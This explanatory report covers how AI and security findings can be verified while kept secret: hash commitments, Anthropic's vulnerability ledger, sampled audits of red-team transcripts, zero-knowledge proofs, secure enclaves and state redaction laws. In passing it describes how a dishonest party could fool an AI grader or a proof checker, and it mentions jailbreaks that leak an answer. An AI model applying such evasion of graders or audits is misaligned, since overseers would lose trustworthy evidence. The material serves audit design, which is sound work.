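A simple commitment uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. If the museum wanted to keep its tester's proofreader messages secret until it had repaired the quiz assistant, it could take these steps:

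1. Write up the finding in a fixed format, with the same fields in the same order and no stray spaces, because even an invisible difference changes the hash.
2. Run the file through the hash function.
3. Publish the hash somewhere that outsiders keep copies, such as a mailing list, and store the file safely.
4. Publish the file, known as the preimage, once the repaired version is live.
5. Let anyone hash the file and compare the result with the string on the mailing list.

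If the museum had meanwhile changed "6 successes" to "2 successes", the two strings wouldn't match.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), which discusses how a company could prove that its customers get the model an auditor certified, defines a commitment scheme as an algorithm that computes *com* = Commit(*m*; *ρ*), where *m* is the message and *ρ* is a random value. The scheme must be hiding, meaning that *com* leaks nothing about *m*, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same *com* to two different messages.

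A good hash function makes the commitment binding. To cheat, the museum would need to find two different files with the same hash, which takes about 2^(*n*/2) attempts for a hash of *n* bits. For a 224-bit hash, a machine computing a billion billion hashes a second would need roughly 160 million years.

Hiding is easier to get wrong. Suppose the museum commits only to the sentence "The tester got the answer in 6 of 40 conversations." The count must be between 0 and 40, so a rival who guesses the wording can hash all 41 versions in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, the museum adds the random value *ρ*, of say 128 bits, to the file before hashing it. It keeps *ρ* secret until the end, then publishes it with the document. The rival would then have to try 2¹²⁸ random values for each version of the sentence.

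### Anthropic's vulnerability ledger

Anthropic began using commitments on April 7, 2026, when it announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in other organizations' software. More than 99 percent of the flaws had no patch yet, so the company could publish very few details. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They printed 15 hashes of unpublished reports and exploits, though they conceded in a footnote that the hidden files "could be empty". They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

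In May Anthropic opened a public ledger of such hashes. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list that "disclosed" on the new site meant reported to a program's maintainers, not made public.

The ledger uses SHA-3-512, a standard hash function whose output is 512 bits long. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the contents of each preimage:

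- the finding's identifier, title and type of bug
- the project, the exact version of the code and the location of the flaw
- the times of discovery and of the record's creation
- the severity ratings from Claude and from an outside security firm
- the description, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw
- a separate hash of the proof of concept

Anthropic records any field it doesn't know, or doesn't commit to, as null. The list of fields has no random value, which probably does no harm when a report is complete, because nobody could guess several paragraphs of technical prose word for word. An entry with mostly null fields would be easier to guess, and adding a random field would remove that risk with almost no extra work.

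Anthropic reveals each finding in stages.

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and the commitment date |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, discovery date and severity ratings |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, project and type of bug, and a page with the preimage |
| Withdrawn before the reveal | The hash and commitment date, struck through |
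| Withdrawn after the reveal | Normally the full page, marked as withdrawn |

Anthropic never removes a hash, but it may withdraw an entry because the finding was wrong, the bug was already known, or somebody edited the details, which created a new hash and entry. If the withdrawal comes before the reveal, readers can't tell which reason applies, since the preimage stays secret. Anthropic can also take back a reveal after publication and withhold the text and preimage again. Anyone who saved the preimage could still check it against the hash.

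As of November 2, the ledger had 7,349 entries (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those findings. Six security firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent.

The 94.2 percent covers only the findings the firms had reviewed, which were about 17 percent of the 37,966 possible flaws Claude had produced (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Anthropic gives priority to the most serious ones, so the reviewed findings aren't a random sample, and the rest could be much better or worse. The percentage also includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, without the firms' independent check.

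### An outside audit

The ledger's most persistent auditor is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and advertises its products at the end of its posts. Cornelißen thinks this commercial interest explains the posts' sharp tone but doesn't make the numbers wrong.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined the data available in early September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) dates that data to August 26. Garrity found 202 entries marked fixed and 245 marked withdrawn. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that severe.

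The hired firms agreed with Claude much more often than maintainers did. In November their ratings matched Claude's exactly for 88 percent of 1,868 findings. Agreement was weakest on "critical" ratings, where it matters most, and the firms upheld only 170 of those 302, or 56 percent. Anthropic explains that maintainers often apply rules specific to their project, which Claude can't see when it rates a flaw. That may account for much of the gap with maintainers, though they also rated a different set of findings. Garrity fairly complains that the ledger omits the CVSS answers behind each severity score, which would help explain the disagreement.

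Garrity also found totals that didn't match. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched findings, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. The main ledger listed 82 CVE numbers, and a separate list on the same site had 70. Different definitions may explain some of this. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, and by November 217 of its 629 patched findings had the status "fixed" in the ledger, according to Cornelißen. But readers who have to work out which of two totals to use have reason to trust both less.

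Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of its own. In VulnCheck's audit, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity misreads a rise in duplicates from two to more than 1,600 as a sign that other people were finding the bugs while Anthropic withheld them. The two counts also aren't comparable, since the August data used a different label, according to EconoTimes. The duplicates are a problem for a different reason, which is that more than a fifth of the ledger's entries repeated other entries.

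On November 2, Anthropic lowered its counts of the findings it had reported to maintainers, those that maintainers had acknowledged, and those it had sent without outside review. It explained that many of the findings had turned out to be duplicates and that it had stopped counting some withdrawn ones.

The confirmation rate also rose, by more than new results can explain. EconoTimes gives the August figures as 4,576 confirmed out of 5,008 reviewed, or 91.4 percent. By November the firms had reviewed 1,368 more findings, but the number confirmed had risen by 1,433. Even if they had confirmed every new finding, the rate would have reached only 93.2 percent, not 94.2. The firms may have changed their minds about some older findings, or Anthropic may have stopped counting some that they had rejected. Either could be legitimate, but readers can't use the hashes of individual findings to check,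 because those hashes fix only the text of the reports, not how Anthropic counts them. Anthropic does publish a hash of the data behind each update, so anyone who kept the August hash could detect a later change to the August record.

The dates need the most caution. At the launch in May, Anthropic wrote that the ledger would let it prove a finding's "existence and commitment date". The site now carries a warning that the "Date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice by September, so an entry dated July 1 might have first appeared on August 26. In that case, the hash would be evidence that the text existed by August 26, but readers would have only Anthropic's word for the July date.

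An independent timestamp would show when a publisher committed to a finding. The *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification*, a 2026 draft, has the publisher send each commitment to several servers run by institutions such as universities. Each server signs a receipt with the time, and the receipts remain valid even if the servers shut down.

### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that the exact text existed by the time the hash was published. If two teams claim to have found the same flaw, an early hash shows that one of them had already written it up. Hashing a severity rating before the maintainer responds can also keep the publisher from quietly lowering it after a disagreement. When one of the hired firms revises its rating, Anthropic displays the new one beside the original.

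The committed text can still be false. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic by early November. He rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity, according to VulnCheck and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Hashing a report doesn't show that it is correct, and committing to a severity rating proves only when somebody made the judgment, not that it was right.

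A commitment also doesn't prove that the publisher has committed to every finding. The museum could also hash two documents, one saying the repaired assistant still leaks the answer and the other saying it never does, then reveal whichever turns out to be convenient. Anthropic's ledger is better protected against this than a single hash in a blog post, because the hashes stay on the list and readers can count the unopened ones. However, no one can make Anthropic add a finding to the ledger or open an entry when its deadline passes. In June, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) counted ten findings that were overdue and still hidden, and Anthropic still had overdue reports to publish in November.

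The security expert Bruce Schneier raised a broader objection in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calling it "a big problem" that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Commitments don't resolve this objection while the documents are secret, but they make it possible to resolve it later. They work well for open-source software because anyone can test the flaw on the old code once the documents are released.

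### A version for AI transcripts

Some red-team transcripts will never be safe to publish, so a developer can't promise to reveal them all. It could instead commit to every transcript and let an outsider read a random sample.

Election officials similarly need to prove that they counted the votes correctly without exposing how individuals voted. In *SOBA*, Benaloh, Jones and colleagues (2011) propose that officials publish the vote records separately for each contest, so that anyone can add them up. The officials also commit to a hidden list linking the records to the ballots. Observers then compare randomly selected ballots with the matching records, which reveals relatively few ballots if the count is sound.

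Suppose a developer's testers have produced 2,000 transcripts, each graded as a successful or failed attack. The developer publishes the grading rule and the number of transcripts, and commits to each transcript together with its grade. Every transcript needs its own random value, because many will consist of a well-known attack followed by a standard refusal. Without the random values, somebody could hash likely combinations to learn which attacks had failed.

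Instead of publishing 2,000 separate hashes, the developer can hash them in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until only one is left to publish. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove later that a particular transcript was in the collection, the developer supplies about 11 of the intermediate hashes.

The outsider must choose the sample after the developer has committed. Otherwise the developer could correct only the grades on the selected transcripts. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking how a company trained a model, follows this order. The company posts its Merkle commitments, and then a random procedure selects which parts of the training to check.

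The simplest method is for the outsider to choose at random, as the auditor does in TRUCE, a system for keeping test data private. But other people can't check that selection, as *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) points out, and might suspect a friendly auditor of picking easy cases. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) suggests deriving the selection from a future public value, such as the result of a named lottery. The outsider would still read the transcripts, but anyone could recompute which ones the lottery had selected.

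The *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification* uses a public service that issues a new random number every three seconds. This is convenient, but a developer who disliked the selection could make a trivial change, commit again, and get a new selection almost immediately. A second attempt would be hard to hide with a single lottery draw named in advance. To expose repeated attempts, the draft's servers report how many commitments each publisher has made recently.

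The outsider reads the selected transcripts under a confidentiality agreement, checks them against the commitment and grades them again. If the developer has misgraded 5 percent of the transcripts, the chance that 59 draws are all correctly graded is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 percent, so there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one is misgraded. The rule of three applies here too, so the outsider needs 29 draws if the error rate is 10 percent, 299 if it is 1 percent and 2,995 if it is 0.1 percent.

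The number of draws needed hardly depends on the size of the collection, so 59 draws work about as well for two million transcripts as for 2,000. At ten minutes each, reading 59 transcripts would take about ten hours. Sampling is much less useful for small collections. If two of the museum's 40 transcripts were misgraded, an outsider would have to read 31 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, and might as well read all 40.

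The calculation assumes that the outsider recognizes every error. An outsider who overlooks one error in five would have only a 91 percent chance of catching at least one in 59 draws, and would need 74 draws for a 95 percent chance. If the outsider finds errors, the sample also gives a rough estimate of how common they are. Three errors in 59 draws would give a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 14 percent.

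A random sample will probably miss a single serious grading error. If one transcript in 2,000 contains usable instructions for a weapon and the developer has graded it as a refusal, 59 draws will include it only about 3 percent of the time. The outsider could improve the odds by taking most of the sample from attacks graded as failures in the most dangerous subject areas, where a hidden success would do the most harm. The outsider should also count a selected transcript as an error if the developer can't produce it, so that the developer can't hide damaging transcripts by claiming to have lost them.

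The developer might still leave bad transcripts out before it commits, and sampling from the list would not reveal them. Committing at the end of each day's testing would help, because the developer would have to decide what to leave out before it knew the overall results. An independent count of conversations would help more. The museum rents its language model, so the supplier's usage records could show whether the tester held 40 conversations or 400. A developer that tests its own model on its own computers has no such supplier, but outside testers could count their own attempts.

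Even with this design, someone outside the company has to read dozens of potentially dangerous transcripts. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle avoid this, but *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* notes that such proofs require far more computation and that the developer must still commit to its data first.

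## Proving a property of a finding without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could use one to support a claim about its transcripts without letting outsiders read them. In 2026 Google used such proofs to announce a dangerous finding that it declined to publish.

### A program, a secret and a result

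The prover needs a checking program that anyone can read and a private input that nobody else sees. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives an example in which the program adds two numbers. The prover runs it on 2 and 3, then publishes the result, 5, with a proof that the program produced it. Anyone can verify the proof, but they can't tell whether the private numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

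To make the proof, software records each step of the run and turns the processor's rules into equations that link one step to the next. The proof shows that its maker has values that satisfy all the equations. Making the proof takes far more computing than the run itself.

Proving that an input exists without showing it is useful when such an input is hard to find, such as a file that crashes a program or a message that makes a chatbot misbehave. Readers learn only that some input passed the checking program's test. They still have to read that program and decide whether passing means what the publisher says it means.

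### Proofs of software flaws

Someone who finds a software flaw may help attackers by publishing it, but a vendor may ignore a private report. DARPA, the US military's research agency, looked for a way to avoid both problems through a program called SIEVE. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) describes the results after one year. A team led by the company Galois took about eight minutes to convince another party that an image converter had a known memory flaw. Trail of Bits worked on a small chip common in household devices. It proved that an exploit could open a smart lock, but did not reveal how the exploit worked. Its proof statements ranged from 86 megabytes to 1.1 gigabytes, and a desktop computer verified them in 23 to 256 seconds.

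*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) extended the Galois work to larger programs. The private input was a malicious file or request, and the checking program ran the flawed software on it and tested for a specified kind of error.

| Software | Steps in the run | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | 5,000 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | 845 MB |
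| FFmpeg, a video and audio tool | 79,000 | 1 hour 22 minutes | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts web connections | 1.3 million | 36 hours 45 minutes | 460 GB |

The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which had let strangers read passwords from other people's connections. To prove the flaw existed, the team had to define a leak in terms a computer could check. They labelled each password with the connection it arrived on, and counted it as a leak if data with that label went out on a different connection. The proof revealed the types of instruction involved and an upper limit on the number of steps, but not which part of OpenSSL was at fault.

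All three flaws were already public, so nobody's safety depended on the secrecy. The proofs were also interactive, which required the prover and the verifier to exchange messages, whereas Google needed a proof that anyone could download.

### Google's withheld circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much ordinary internet traffic. A large enough quantum computer could break it by running a circuit, which is a fixed sequence of elementary operations. The main resources it needs are qubits, which serve as the computer's memory, and Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes.

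In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (March 2026), Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues reported two circuits for the attack. One needs at most 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs more qubits but fewer gates. They estimated that either could run in minutes on a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits, about a twentieth of the number previously estimated.

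The Google team had published its circuits in full for earlier attacks. This time it worried that detailed circuits would help criminals or hostile states. The flaw is also very hard to fix, because whole currencies would have to change their cryptography. But publishing nothing also seemed dangerous, since people who think an attack is harder than it is may delay that change. Publishing the numbers without evidence would have been a problem too, because a currency's value depends partly on public confidence, and a baseless claim that someone can break it is itself a kind of attack. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote that Google had discussed the matter with the US government, and they urged other research teams to use the same kind of proof.

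Google's checking program takes a secret circuit and does four things:

1. It publishes a hash of the circuit, which commits Google to that exact version.
2. It derives 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own bytes, so Google can't pick easy ones.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input and checks the answers.
4. It confirms that the circuit stays within stated limits, which for the smaller circuit are 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates.

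If a circuit gave wrong answers for more than 1 percent of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. Normally, 299 tests without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that the error rate is no higher than 1 percent, but Google needed more because it ran the tests in private. With only 299, a cheat could make a trivial change to a faulty circuit, get a new set of inputs, and expect to pass after about 20 attempts. An error rate of 1 percent is acceptable because it would make the whole attack fail at most 1 percent of the time.

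The proof covers one step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve. The full attack repeats this step 28 times, with some table lookups, for a total of about 81 million Toffoli gates in the smaller circuit. Readers can calculate this total themselves. The estimates of physical qubits and running time depend on assumptions about future hardware that the proof does not support.

### A forgery and a rediscovery

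Two weeks later, Trail of Bits published a proof of a false claim that Google's verification software accepted. Keegan Ryan, who made the proof, had found bugs in the checking program that made it accept an invalid circuit and miscount the resources the circuit used. The proof reported 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which appeared to beat both of Google's circuits.

An expert would have distrusted a count of zero, but Ryan could have chosen any number, including a believable one. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims stood. The cryptography had worked as intended, correctly proving that the program accepted Ryan's input, but the program didn't check everything Google thought it did. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead of scientific experts. Ryan could find the bugs only because Google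 had published the checking program with good instructions.

The circuits themselves stayed secret for about two months. On June 1, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) described circuits with similar resource requirements and included code for building and testing them. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a hundred people, working with AI agents in an open contest, had improved on these circuits by late July, reaching 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates. The contest's task was slightly easier than Google's, so the table gives a version adapted to the full attack.

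| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | A proof |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | A proof |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | The design and code |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | The design and code |
| ECDSA.Fail, adapted | 1,162 | 1.7 million | The design and code |

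Long and colleagues call their comparison with Google contextual, because the circuits still differ in how they count costs and handle errors.

Craig Gidney, who found the improvement at Google and coauthored its paper, had not expected the secret to last the year. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that the team had published the key technique four months earlier, in a paper on a different algorithm. Anyone could work out the circuits by reading the two papers together, as Schrottenloher did.

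Gidney now thinks Google should "just publish openly", and expects similar proofs to fail even when no earlier paper reveals the secret. Announcing a solution and refusing to share it attracts more people to the problem, perhaps a hundred times as many in a field as small as quantum computing. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. Criminals and governments can also learn from the proof whom to threaten for the details. Gidney considers the benefits negligible by comparison.

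That seems too harsh about the proof as evidence. For two months it was the best public support for a claim that turned out to be right, and people planning a move to safer cryptography could act on it. But it was a poor way to keep a secret that had to last for years, since Google's own target for completing the move is 2029. A proof might keep a jailbreak secret for long enough if the developer can block it within weeks. The details should still be published afterwards, as Trail of Bits argues, because defenders need them and a proof gives other researchers nothing to build on.

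### What a proof about an AI model would need

Suppose the museum wants to prove, without revealing the proofreader messages, that its old quiz assistant leaked the answer. The program it uses for the proof has to run the assistant on those messages. Searching a transcript for the answer would not be enough, because the museum could have typed the assistant's replies itself.

That proof requires a fixed model, so the museum would need to commit to the weights (the numbers that define a model), the standing instructions, the settings and the random numbers that help choose each word. But the museum rents its language model and doesn't have the weights, so only the supplier could make the proof. Outside red-teamers who test a closed model are in the same position. A developer could help them by signing each reply, so they could later prove what the model had written. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari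 (2026) examined Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that none offers a signed certificate tying a final answer to the input and the model that produced it.

The program also needs a test of harm that a computer can apply. Searching for the quiz answer is easy, but the museum's grading rule also counts replies that leave only one possible answer, and recognizing those takes judgment. Judging whether instructions for a weapon would work is much harder. A developer could use a second AI model as the grader, but would also have to prove that model's run. A dishonest developer could look for text that fools the grader, much as Ryan looked for an input that fooled Google's program, and nobody else would see it. If the grading rule is itself too hazardous to publish, outsiders can't read the checking program.

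A success rate is harder to prove than a single leak. Google could draw random test inputs because every point on the curve is an equally good test. There is no comparable way to draw a random jailbreak, so readers could conclude little from a proof that a model refused 9,024 attacks unless they knew how the attacks were chosen.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a system that avoids some of these difficulties. The developer commits to a model before an auditor chooses the test, so the developer can't adjust the model to pass it. The auditor might measure the probability the model assigns to a set of refusals, which can be calculated exactly, but this is different from judging what the model writes when someone attacks it. The system also hides the model's weights but not the test questions, whereas a red team mainly needs to hide the attack. Liang and colleagues warn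 against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of safety.

### The cost of proving a model's output

Proofs about language models now take much less computing time than they did, but the published timings are for small models. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey, gives figures for two systems, zkLLM and zkPyTorch, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM on another model. Model size is usually given in parameters, or weights, and text length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

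| System | Parameters | Time to make the proof | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | Main operations for 512 tokens |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Main operations for 512 tokens |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds | A whole run |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes | A whole run of 2,048 tokens |
| zkPyTorch | 8 billion | 150 seconds | One token |

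Verification takes less than half a second for zkLLMPoT and 2.36 seconds for zkLLM on the 7-billion-parameter model. The zkLLMPoT times are the least certain, because Liang and colleagues measured the operations separately on synthetic data and added up the results.

At 150 seconds a token, proving one 500-token reply would take almost 21 hours, and 40 such replies would take about five weeks. With zkLLM, 40 transcripts of 2,048 tokens would take under ten hours. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also presents a method that takes milliseconds. It opens randomly chosen parts of the calculation for inspection, but each proof contains some of the model's weights, so a developer who keeps the model secret might not accept it.

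Today's leading models are far larger than any in the table. Ansari says zero-knowledge proofs of model output need five to ten years of research, because the overhead at that scale is orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) similarly describes the best current systems as "early-stage infrastructure". Both mainly discuss proving answers as a service produces them. A red team might need to prove only a few dozen transcripts and could wait days for the result, so proofs of findings may become practical sooner if someone solves the grading problem.

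### Audits inside secure hardware

A less compute-intensive way to keep both the model and the test secret is to run them on a chip that neither side can inspect. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the chip encrypts the memory of a protected area, often called an enclave, with keys the machine's operator never has. The chip also signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, so a remote party can check what is running before sending anything secret.

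The developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the evaluator doesn't want the developer to see the test questions and train on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators especially badly.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a procedure that uses PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined. One party rents the enclave and can switch it off, but has no other privilege. The developer uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions and scoring code. They can exchange mock versions beforehand to check that the model, questions and code work together. The enclave runs the test only after both have approved it, then releases the result.

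OpenMined first tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports that they used a biology dataset and an open-source model instead of one of Anthropic's models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) later concluded that the technique needed significant efficiency improvements before it would work for the most advanced systems.

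In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first double-blind test of a proprietary model that it considers frontier class, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the auditing organization AVERI ran unreleased prompts on the model. They did not see its weights, and Google did not see the prompts or replies.

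The most detailed public cost figures come from an older prototype. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran three benchmarks of 500 prompts each on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar machine without one, and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). Most of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors, and the team expected an enclave on a GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. The compressed model answered 51.4 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the full version, so an audit of one doesn't exactly describe the other. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt the links between GPUs, which allows enclaves to run models too large for a single chip.

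Unlike zero-knowledge proofs, secure hardware requires everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have broken several secure hardware designs. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on different manufacturers' hardware so that people can choose which result to trust. But then a flaw in any one of the chips could leak the model and the questions.

Enclaves also suit fixed lists of questions better than red teaming, in which a tester reads each reply before writing the next attack. They might be more useful once testing is over. A developer could load its committed transcripts into an enclave with a grading model that an outsider chose, and release only the number of successful attacks. No person outside the company would read the attacks, although the count's accuracy would depend on the grader.

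An audit in an enclave doesn't by itself show that customers get the model the auditors tested. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public service in an enclave too, so that each reply comes with signed evidence of which model produced it and how that model scored. None of the four providers Ansari examined offers secure-hardware processing as part of its standard model service. Ansari thinks they could add it within two or three years, and attributes the delay to their product decisions rather than missing technology.

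## What the law requires when a safety document is redacted

AI developers have so far used commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves voluntarily, but since January 2026 a California law has set conditions on how they may redact the safety documents it requires them to publish. New York and Illinois have adopted almost the same conditions, and from 2028 Illinois will also require an outside auditor who can read the unredacted text.

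### California's conditions

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The law (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card.

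A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law therefore does not cover many red-team findings, such as a chatbot that leaks private data or gives bad medical advice.

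A developer may make redactions that are "necessary" to protect:

- its own trade secrets
- its own cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States

A developer may also redact whatever another federal or state law requires it to. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years. However, it must describe the redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a developer that removes a passage about an unrepaired safeguard could decline to name the safeguard.

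The redaction clause doesn't name any official who may demand the full text. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a violation, and a court could presumably order the developer to produce the text as evidence. But the Attorney General would first need a reason to sue, and might have only the developer's notice to rely on. An employee who had read both the full and redacted versions could report an unjustified cut. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they tell the Attorney General that they have reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the law.

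Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have disclosed more to outsiders. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public documents. Developers now send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

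### The museum's record under these rules

SB 53 does not cover the museum's quiz assistant, because the museum is not a frontier developer and the harm at stake, a lost mug, is not catastrophic. The table gives a plausible reading of what the law would let the museum black out if it did apply and the museum published the rest of its record.

| Field | Possible legal ground for removing it |
|---|---|
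| Model version and settings | Trade secrets or cybersecurity for the standing instructions; none for the version number |
| Threat model | None |
| Attack text | Cybersecurity, at least until version 3.3 is live |
| Transcript | Cybersecurity for the attack messages; perhaps a privacy law for the tester's account name |
| Attempts and successes | None |
| Grading rule | None |
| Tester skill and hours | None |
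| Severity | None |
| Fix status | Cybersecurity for the wording of the new instructions; none for the retest counts |

A reader might find a note in place of the removed text, such as "three messages removed because they still work on the public version". A museum that wanted to reveal less might print only "attack text, cybersecurity", which arguably also states the character of the cut and its justification.

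Readers would keep nearly all the harmless fields, which looks like a good result for them. But the museum doesn't have to publish its record at all. SB 53 requires only summaries of the risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps taken under the framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the provisions dropped from SB 1047, an earlier bill the governor vetoed, included a requirement to disclose testing.

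The museum could therefore write, "We tested the assistant for leaks and judged the risk to be low." This leaves out every field except the severity. But the museum has not redacted anything from the document it published, so on a plain reading it doesn't have to give readers notice. The five-year rule wouldn't apply either, because it covers only redacted information, so the museum could delete the 40 transcripts.

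The law thus regulates blacked-out text much more closely than paraphrase, although paraphrase can remove more of the evidence. This gives developers a small incentive to paraphrase, because a developer that blacks out a number has to explain why and store the original, but doesn't have to do either if it replaces the number with "limited".

SB 53 limits what a summary can claim, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the museum wrote that its tester had never obtained the answer, the 6 successes would prove the statement false. A claim of "low risk" would be much harder to challenge, especially since the ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

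### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an annual independent audit with a redacted public report. The *Guide to the RAISE Act* adds that the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division could have asked to read a developer's unredacted safety protocol.

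Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewritten version of New York's frontier AI law on March 27, 2026, which closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The text from the New York State Senate (2026) drops the audit and the right to read the unredacted protocol, and its redaction clause is California's with trivial changes. But a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it could ask for attempt counts or testers' hours without a new law.

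Illinois restored the audit requirement when its governor signed SB 315 on July 7, 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |
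| What the public receives | A framework and summaries of risk assessments, with redactions | The same | The same, plus a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report |
| What the state receives | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports, normally within 15 days | The same, but incident reports within 72 hours | The same as New York, plus the redacted audit report |
| What an auditor must see | No audit required | No audit required | Unredacted versions of everything published under the act |
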